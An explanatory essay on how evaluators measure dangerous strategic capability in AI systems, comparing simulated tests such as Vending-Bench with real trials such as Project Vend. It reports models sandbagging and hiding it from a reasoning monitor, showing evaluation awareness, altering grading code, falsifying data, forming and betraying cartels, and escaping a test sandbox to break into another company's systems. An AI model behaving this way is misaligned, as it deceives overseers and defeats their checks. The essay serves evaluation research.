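# The hazard of directly measuring dangerous strategic capability in AI systems

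## What is dangerous strategic capability, and what does it mean to measure it directly?

AI developers, government institutes and independent groups run dangerous capability evaluations, which test new AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm. Many of these evaluations look for knowledge of weapons or skill at breaking into computers. *Dangerous strategic capability* is harder to test. It is the ability to plan, acquire resources, influence people and defeat opposition well enough to gain power that others cannot take back. Evaluators can look for it with exercises that affect nobody outside the laboratory. They can also *measure it directly* by letting the system use it with real resources, real opponents or real access to the world.

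Before a developer releases a model, an evaluator may have to report whether it could, running as an agent (a program that takes actions by itself over many steps), start with a small sum of money, build it up, find allies and gain influence in a town or market while people there push back. She can test it in a simulated town, where the rivals are programs and the money is a number in a database. If the system does well, she may have learned only that it is good at the simulation. If it does badly, the simulation may have left out opportunities that a real town would offer. She can instead give the system a bank account and let it act in a real town, where she doesn't have to wonder whether the rivals are realistic. But if the system has the capability, she will find out because it now holds money, allies and influence that somebody has to take away from it.

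Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) faced a mild version of this choice in *Business Arena*, which tests whether AI agents can run a trading company. They judged a live business unsuitable for a first test because errors could waste real money, mislead customers or break regulations. The losses would be irreversible, and the researchers couldn't repeat the test under the same market conditions. They built a simulated marketplace instead, but then had to show that success in it was evidence of the ability to run a real company.

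### What the capability consists of

A useful starting point is the list of dangerous capabilities that Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up at Google DeepMind and a number of other companies, universities and research groups. They had in mind harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the political order. The list, which they do not claim is complete, has nine entries. Four of them sit close to strategy:

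- **Political strategy**: the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, including in situations with many actors and a rich social context.
- **Long-horizon planning**: making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and doing so in new settings without much trial and error.
- **Persuasion and manipulation**: shaping people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and getting them to do things they would not otherwise do.
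- **Self-proliferation**: breaking out of the local computing environment, earning revenue, buying cloud computing with it and running a large number of other AI systems.

The other five are cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development (building new AI systems or adapting existing ones) and situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell training, testing and real use apart.

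An evaluator cannot measure strategic capability by testing the entries one at a time and adding up the results, because strategy is largely a matter of combining them. Shevlane and colleagues also expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities. A system might write very persuasive letters but send them to someone with no influence, or tell a successful lie that loses it an ally it needs a month later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as a separate dimension called strategic competence, which includes anticipating how other agents will respond, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first actions fail. The paper distinguishes it from competence at tasks but grants that the two overlap. Strategic problems, unlike mathematics problems, can change in response to what the system does, as when a rival firm changes its prices.

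Adding up a system's separate abilities can also understate its strategic capability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that several moderate abilities may support effective action once a suitable workflow joins them. A missing ability may not matter much, since a system with money can hire people or use other AI systems to supply it, as when a good strategist who programs poorly hires a programmer.

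The idea is older than current AI models. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "strategizing" as a power alongside social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and a system's ability to improve its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, describes it as the skill of achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Bostrom defined all these powers relative to the competition, and counted one as "super" only if it far exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The comparison is useful even with a lower threshold. Strategic capability has no fixed scale, such as sums done per hour, because the result depends on who the opponent is and how hard they resist.

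The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputed Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse and has not taken over the world. The objection has force, so the definition needs a second term, *reach*, which is the part of the real world that a system can affect during a test, such as the internet, accounts, money and people. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno gives the example of propaganda. An AI system can produce it in bulk, but political influence also takes an audience and a platform. A test of strategic capability has to find out, among other things, whether a system could build such an audience from nothing,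 so an evaluator who gives it a large following at the start skips part of the test.

The last words of the definition, "that others cannot take back", separate dangerous strategic capability from ordinary success in business or politics. A company that corners a market, for example, can lose it again. No responsible test could run until the power became irreversible, so even with direct measurement, evaluators see only the early part of the process and have to infer the rest.

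### Could it, and would it

*Capability* is what a system could do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, could open the neighbours' front door but never does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", with quotation marks because some systems may not literally try. The framework also distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. A test records only performance, so the evaluator has to infer competence from it.

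Propensity can shift sharply with circumstances. In *PropensityBench* (2025), two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, scored 2.2% and 7.8% for unsafe propensity under standard conditions. When the testers put models under pressure and removed the obvious signs of danger, scores rose as high as 59.3%. The same study found that safety propensity was largely independent of general capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises existing propensity tests for confusing propensity with capability, or with refusal, when the situations vary in difficulty. For example, if a model declines to draw up a plan for taking over a company, the evaluator does not know whether it could have done so.

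Shevlane and colleagues propose a cautious rule that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. That rule puts capability first, and capability is the main subject of what follows. Propensity also matters during a direct test, because it determines what the system does with the money and access the evaluator has given it.

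### How evaluators draw an ability out

*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability by using prompts or tools, training it further, or switching off its safeguards. It matters because models often have abilities that nobody has yet found. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its intermediate steps greatly improved its answers. In a more worrying example from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people discovered only after a system's release that it consistently provided bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

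Regulators have begun to ask for serious elicitation. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods should also match what a potential misuser could do. For example, an evaluator might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training on the task.

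According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also provides for outside evaluators to have access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Safeguards such as trained refusals hide ability without removing it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent letter learns little from a refusal, and a determined misuser may later find a way around it. The drawback is that the system under test is, by design, less restrained than the one the public will use.

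Elicitation can also fail because of the model itself. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. An agent may be showing it when it remarks in its working notes that its "customers" all write in the same style. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. For example, a model might answer chemistry questions wrongly because a high score would delay its release. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) report that researchers have made language models underperform on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their scores on general ones.

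### What a result stands for

A *proxy* is a safer task whose result evaluators take as evidence about a capability they do not test. The list of dangerous capabilities already contains one, since Shevlane and colleagues give a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs as an example of political strategy. Someone who forecasts elections well may not be able to win one. A *harmless surrogate* is a closer kind of proxy, a safe task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say" is meant to be a harmless surrogate for manipulation. In it, the model must lead an unsuspecting human partner to say a word chosen in advance.

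A *lower bound* on a system's capability is a level it has been shown to reach, though it may be able to do more. An agent that turns $10,000 into $15,000 in a month might have made far more with better tools or a second attempt. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general rule that behavioural tests give lower bounds on capability, but no upper bounds unless the system under test cooperates. The field's use of these terms is not entirely consistent. Grey and Segerie write that dangerous capability evaluations establish upper bounds, and a page later that evaluations can confirm an ability but never prove its absence. These statements are consistent only if "upper bound" means the best performance anyone has so far drawn out of the model, which is still a lower bound in the sense used here.

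Several terms describe the setting of a test. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment in which a system can act without affecting anything outside. In the marketplace of Pan and colleagues, for instance, each agent can run programs in its own workspace but has no permission to open the simulator's code or its hidden data. A *cyber range* is a practice network for attack and defence. It might be a copy of a company's computers, with invented staff and payroll, that a model has to break into. *Containment* covers all the technical and human measures that keep a test from affecting anything outside it, such as the sandbox or an employee who reads every e-mail before it goes out.

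*Counterfactual risk* is the risk that a test adds beyond what would exist without it. Testing a model that the public can already use adds less risk than testing one that would otherwise be kept from the public. *Gain-of-function research* means experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The dispute in virology is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, for instance by helping a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Shevlane and colleagues thought that some work that deliberately trains dangerous abilities into AI models is arguably comparable to gain-of-function research.

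### From questions to the open world

Tests of strategic capability differ mainly in how much they let the system do and whether real people oppose it. Grey and Segerie call the resources and opportunities a test provides "affordances" and recommend varying them from minimal to maximal. Four positions along that range cover most tests.

Question-and-answer tests are at the indirect end of the range. The evaluator asks the model how it would win over a hostile board of directors, or which of two governments will give way in a negotiation, and scores the reply. These tests are inexpensive, anyone can repeat them exactly, and the model does nothing except answer. The main risk is a wrong inference, though an answer about weapons can itself be hazardous. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains why the usual scores are poor proxies for risk. Knowledge scores alone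 overstate risk, because a model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. Refusal rates can understate risk, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable help on the few it answers. Ratings of how harmful the answers are cover only the questions the model answered.

A closed simulation also tests how a model acts over time. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with a million dollars in cash and no customers, and is scored on the cash left at the end. *Business Arena* adds competitors that change their prices, suppliers whose costs vary, false rumours about demand, and fines for trading without approval. Of the 15 models that Pan and colleagues tested, the best finished with a mean net worth of $188,488 and the worst with $20,856. Just over half of all runs lost money, and the best strategy written by human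 experts earned more than twice as much as the best model.

In a closed simulation, an evaluator can watch plans meet obstacles, rerun the same market with another model, and switch off parts of the simulation, as Pan and colleagues did, to check that high scores come from good decisions and not from a quirk of the software. Mistakes cost nobody any money. However, the result depends on what the designers put into the simulated world, and CSIS adds that safe tests cannot fully reproduce real crises and, after recent failures of containment, should not try to. Those failures also show that a test meant to be closed may not stay closed. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

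Live tests with limits involve real people. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, evaluated GPT-4 before its release, it used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. An evaluator testing strategic capability could go further and give an agent a few hundred dollars, a list of people it may contact and a supervisor who can stop it, then see how people respond when they have their own interests and no script. But those people may not have agreed to take part, and they can lose time or money or suffer distress. The limits also affect the result, since an agent that can spend only $300 and needs permission for every message cannot show what it would do with more money and freedom.

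The most direct measurement is an open-ended test in the real world. The system has money, accounts, internet access and months of time, and it faces resistance from competitors, officials and customers pursuing their own interests. The evaluator doesn't have to show that simulated rivals behave like real ones, and she can see strategies that no test designer anticipated. However, she can't repeat the test under the same conditions and may not be able to reverse its effects. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation. Even in this kind of test, a success gives only a lower bound on the system's capability, and a failure may come from bad luck, weak elicitation or sandbagging.

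## Why might a faithful test need real resources, real opponents and real reach?

The case for direct measurement follows from the definition of the capability. Strategic capability is the ability to win against resistance, so an evaluator who leaves out the resistance leaves out part of what she wants to measure. Someone who favours a real test could argue in four steps:

1. A system shows how it plans under loss and scarcity only when it can lose real resources.
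2. Real opponents adapt, coordinate and call on institutions such as courts, banks and the press, and no program imitates them well.
3. A simulation contains only the moves that its designer listed in advance, while a good strategist finds moves that nobody listed.
4. A test without these conditions can therefore miss a dangerous ability, or credit a system with one that would fail outside the laboratory.

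The evidence supports the claim about opponents most strongly and the claim about resources least.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. One reason is that many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they claim to, since a model can often use a shortcut to pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Good scores also fail to predict how a model treats its users. Models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every failure.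 For example, some safety training fails when a user rephrases a harmful request in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues think tests often overstate how useful AI systems are in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. An evaluator looking for danger also has to worry about understatement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied step-by-step records of agents' work and found errors in both directions. Some agents raised their scores by finding the answers online or altering the code that graded them. Missing tools and faulty grading lowered other scores. On a simulated airline help desk, errors and ambiguities in the tasks understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed on all five attempts at a task.

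That is a good reason to distrust a single score, but a weaker reason to move the test into the real world, because an evaluator can correct a grading error or add a missing tool in the laboratory. The argument for direct measurement depends on a gap between laboratory results and real-world capability that remains after such fixes.

### What a model answers and what an agent does

A test probably differs most from the real situation when the evaluator describes the situation to a model and asks what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example in which the tester tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent really in that position would see a chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, some files and an e-mail mentioning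 that a new version is coming, and nobody would tell it that it had a decision to make.

To infer the agent's conduct from the model's answer, we have to assume that the answer still holds once the model has a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions, and that conduct in one situation carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly attack the first assumption. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue, and usually a menu of actions. An agent receives long, untidy streams of information, builds its own sequences of actions, and adjusts to feedback over many steps. Its scaffold also changes how it processes information, by letting it store notes, retrieve them and break a plan into parts.

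Proponents of realistic tests cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. Other studies measured ability directly. In one, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, which used machine-learning problems, a scaffold raised the share of a model's solutions that beat the median human competitor from 13.6% to 59.1%.

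Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave the question open. They study propensity and set capability tests aside, but the point about scaffolds also applies to strategy. A model that gives a poor answer about winning over a hostile board might do much better with notes, a diary and a month of replies from the directors. Another might answer excellently but forget in the second week what it promised in the first.

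But this argument only supports testing agents instead of asking questions. An evaluator can put an agent into a simulated company as easily as a real one, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think tests can become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. Finding out whether a simulation is enough requires running the same kind of task in both settings.

### A simulated shop and a real one

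The closest published pair of simulated and real tests comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that simulated a vending-machine business and then helped to run a real one. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed the simulation, *Vending-Bench*, to measure whether a model stays coherent over a long task and whether it can acquire capital, which many hypothetical AI disasters require.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for products, e-mails wholesalers, orders stock and sets prices. When it e-mails a real wholesaler, another language model writes the reply using real information about that firm. A formula simulates the customers. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a normal sales level and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above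 the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise.

Each model played five times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a mean net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But the model's results varied widely, and its worst run ended at $476. In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not arrived, announced that it was closing the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee.

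Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), the first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The goods, the customers and their money were real. The suppliers were only partly real, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model, and the e-mail tool could not send real e-mails.

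The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*. Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for sensitive items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Overnight on 31 March it began claiming to be a person, and it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

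Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the agent's business did much better than before. Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, showed it what each item had cost, let it browse supplier websites and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash and an AI colleague that designed merchandise. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits the checking procedures more than the chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

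Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the shop in their newsroom. A reporter's account appeared in Hebrew in Globes as *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. While only a handful of staff were in the chat, the agent, Claudius, then running on Sonnet 3.7, kept strictly to its rules. The newspaper then admitted almost 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway. It gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing".

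| | Simulated business | Real shop, phase one | Real shop, phase two | Newsroom trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, best Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff in three cities | Almost 70 journalists |
| Purchases | Orders to simulated wholesalers | Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | A person checked each purchase | Human approval, later up to $80 alone |
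| Length | Five runs per model, up to 2,000 messages each | About a month, once | Several months, with changes along the way | Three weeks, once |
| Result | $500 became $2,218 on average for the best model | $1,000 became just under $800 | Losing weeks largely disappeared | Loss of more than $1,000 |

In both the simulation and the real shop, agents lost track of the facts during long runs. A simulated agent tried to report a fee to the FBI, and the real shop's agent promised to turn up in a blazer. But the simulation did not reveal the problem that cost the real shop most, which was customers talking the agent out of its money. The two studies also don't show how large the gap between simulated and real performance is, because Backlund and Petersson published no score for Sonnet 3.7 and the agents had different tools and customers.

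Andon Labs has since built some of its experience with real machines into a new simulation. The additions include adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Scores have risen steeply. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with an average of $15,515 after a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 second, with $11,182. Anthropic's two reports on the real shop cover models only up to Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show whether these gains would carry over to a real shop in a newsroom.

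### Which of the conditions have to be real

Real money matters less than it seems to, because a language model receives a bank balance as text whether or not the money exists. Backlund and Petersson used simulated dollars to impose scarcity, a daily fee and the threat of bankruptcy. Unless a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, an evaluator can observe how it plans in the face of losses without risking real money.

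Real money changes how other people behave. People have reason to spend an afternoon coaxing a system into giving them a free PlayStation, but not a database entry. Real money also provides better evidence about earning. When a stranger pays for something, the evaluator knows that somebody wanted it, whereas a simulated customer's purchases reflect only the preferences its designer chose. Evaluators therefore need real buyers to support a claim that a system can acquire resources from people who are free to refuse.

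The newsroom trial is the best evidence about opponents, because the model and the shop stayed the same while the opposition grew from a handful of people to almost 70. The journalists haggled, lied and ganged up, none of which the formula in Vending-Bench could do. At Anthropic, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted for a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a colleague called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Anthropic had to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

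Still, these were unusual opponents. They were amusing themselves and had little to lose, and most of them were there to find weaknesses. Institutions were barely involved. When Claudius and Seymour Cash agreed to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, it was an employee who pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. A system gaining power in a town would face competitors, lawyers and officials with much stronger reasons to resist, and we can learn little from the shop about how it would fare against them.

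The claim about unforeseen moves is right in principle but easy to overstate. Designers choose what a simulation contains. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, reviews several simulated businesses, including two that each cover a single online store and one that covers a single supermarket. An agent can still attempt something nobody planned for, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it turned to the FBI. The evaluator then sees the attempt but not what would have followed. Backlund and Petersson had written replies for wholesalers but not for federal agents. In the real shop, Claudius tried to hire a member of staff as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The employee could have said yes, and Anthropic would have had to deal with the consequences.

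Even so, Claudius had little reach. In phase two it still could not make a payment without a person, so the shop can't show whether a capable system would find routes to power that its testers had overlooked. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence that agents find such routes, though it came from a cybersecurity test and involved computers more than people. Andon Labs has gone further since Project Vend, with agents that run physical stores and hire human employees, its founders told the technology podcast Latent Space. Anthropic has moved on to a marketplace, the last trial described in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

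### What a real test cannot show either

Like a simulation, a direct test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because its budget, its length and weak elicitation all limit what it can find. Anthropic attributed many of the failures in phase one to missing tools and weak instructions, and the better results of phase two suggest that it was right. If the company had stopped after the first month, it would probably have underestimated the model.

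A direct test also usually runs once. In Vending-Bench the best model increased its net worth in three runs out of five, so a tester who ran it only once would have had a 40% chance of seeing no gain. If a system would succeed in one attempt out of ten, a single test would miss this nine times out of ten. The evaluator would need 29 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. A laboratory can run 29 simulated years, but 29 attempts on the same real town would not be independent, because the inhabitants would remember the earlier ones.

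Project Vend shows how quickly test conditions change. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals and moved on to other tricks. Later they tried to mislead it less often, which is partly why the company turned to the *Journal*. Meanwhile, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the AI colleagues, so it cannot say exactly how much each change contributed to the results.

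A direct test also has to stop before any seizure of power, so the evaluator must still infer what would have happened next, and that inference can be wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that an agent might behave well in the short term while working towards a harmful goal over a longer one. A month-long test in a shop would not reveal that.

There is also a good case that some strategic skill shows up without real stakes. Andon Labs runs a competitive version of its simulation in which several agents sell from vending machines at the same location. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this simulated months later. In a later contest, described in *AI Model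 Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them, and Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements.

These models can form an alliance and betray it, and an evaluator could learn this without harming anyone. But she wouldn't know whether the same tricks would work on people, because the victims were other AI agents, and Claudius's dealings with the journalists suggest that such agents can be very easy to fool.

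### What needs reality and what probably does not

Simulation is probably enough to test planning under scarcity, dividing up resources and recovering from setbacks. An evaluator can repeat these situations often enough to separate skill from luck, and in the shop, the breakdowns over long runs had already appeared in simulation. Simulation is probably also enough to test whether a model can deceive or bargain at all. Testing whether its deception and bargaining work on people requires human participants, but perhaps not real money or an open internet connection.

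A test most needs real conditions when the outcome depends on how a society responds. This is the case when a system must win support or money from people who are free to refuse, keep that backing when rivals and officials organise against it, or find an opening that nobody had thought to guard. Success at these tasks in a simulation depends on the designers' assumptions about what customers, banks and courts would do, and the evaluator does not know whether those assumptions are right.

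## What can indirect proxies and lower bounds show, and where do they fail?

An evaluator who keeps her test out of the real world must use proxies, such as a simulated market or a practice network. If an agent breaks into a practice network, she knows it can break into networks of that kind, but if it fails, she knows only that it did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

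### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a type of programming flaw that lets an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. The model exploited 5% of them. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the 5% as an upper limit would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

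Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn against treating any failure as an upper bound on a system's capability. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything it can do, and a system that nearly succeeds at each part of a dangerous task may pick up the missing skill while working on it.

Successes need checking as well. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score may not predict how it would do on the different problems an attacker faces. A model may also succeed for the wrong reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, contains an example from biology. A model had to decide which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim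 versions worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test software contained the phrase "single_true".

How much a failed test rules out depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that an agent succeeds with the same probability *p* in every attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. So 20 runs without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 14% per attempt. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 20 runs and appear harmless in more than a third of such tests.

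Even a low success rate can matter if a system, or a person misusing it, can keep trying. At 3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. To lower the upper bound on that rate to 3%, an evaluator would need 99 runs without a success, and to lower it to 0.1%, almost 3,000.

The results for Astra show how easily a short test misses rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. This test measured propensity, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of capability.

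The 95% figure accounts only for chance, not for a poor prompt, a missing tool or a model that held back. If one of these problems affects all 3,000 runs, the large number of runs does not correct for it.

### Ten steps in a row

Evaluators often test the steps of a dangerous plan separately, because running the whole plan would take too long or do harm. They then have to infer from the separate scores whether the system could carry out the whole plan.

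Suppose a plan has ten steps and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If every step must work the first time, the plan succeeds 11% of the time (0.8^10). Now suppose the agent may try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2^3), so it completes the whole plan 92% of the time (0.992^10). The same component score is therefore consistent with a plan that usually fails or usually works, depending on whether the agent can retry.

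Which figure is more accurate depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. To recover, it has to notice that a step failed and still be able to try again. An agent can usually try a second password, but a director who catches it lying may never talk to it again. This makes retries less useful in strategy than in programming, although an agent that loses one director can sometimes turn to another.

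The evaluator also needs to know why the agent fails 20% of the time. Retries help if it fails at random, but not if it always succeeds at four kinds of step and never at a fifth. In that case, any plan that includes the fifth kind will fail.

Published results can count the tasks a model solves at least once or give its average success rate. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios. OpenAI reports that the model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine solved scenarios matter more if an attacker can retry after each failure, and the average matters more if the first failure alerts the defenders.

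### Why a capable system can fail a test

Safety training can make a model look less able than it is. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. For its most sensitive biology tests, the company also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

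A test can also miss a capability by ending too soon. OpenAI's experts set Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies working at once as helpers, and did not give it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The version it broke into turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release.

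Sometimes a system takes a route that the test does not count. In the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, Astra could not exploit the known flaw described to it, but it then recalled a different flaw from its training and used that to take control of the program. In another benchmark, ExploitGym, a judge gives credit only for breaking in through the intended flaw. That rule is sensible for measuring one skill, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the target is safe from the model should worry just as much about a break-in by another route.

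The most serious omissions are the threats that nobody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological dangers that people miss. In a test of strategy, an agent might get what it wants through a supplier that a company owes money to, when the test's designers had considered only the company's board.

### Models that hold back

A model may also fail on purpose. OpenAI tested whether it would notice this by telling Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. An AI monitor then checked each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deliberate failure.

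When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. When OpenAI told it to do badly on the knowledge test and mentioned that someone was monitoring its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor worked about as well as before. Still, a developer can no longer rule out sandbagging with much confidence by reading a model's reasoning.

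Some researchers propose training a model further on the task, which might bring out abilities it would otherwise withhold. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. It cannot work for methods that people have not discovered. This is a particular problem for strategy, where the worrying moves are often new.

Evaluation awareness is a related difficulty. Apollo found that Astra mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The earlier model GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Apollo could not compare Astra with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

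OpenAI made that comparison in a simulation of its own staff's ordinary coding work, where Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. These rates are probably lower than Apollo's because Apollo's scenarios tempt models to deceive, which makes them look more like tests. In real coding sessions, which involved a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%.

All these rates are lower bounds, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Astra can do much more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, under this condition, Sol could solve half of competition mathematics problems 3.6 minutes long and Astra half of those 30.9 minutes long, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

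If a model suspects a test but does its best anyway, the result is still a fair measure of its ability. The suspicion matters if the model then holds back or behaves better than it otherwise would. Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misconduct were weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, given the high rates of test awareness and the short testing period.

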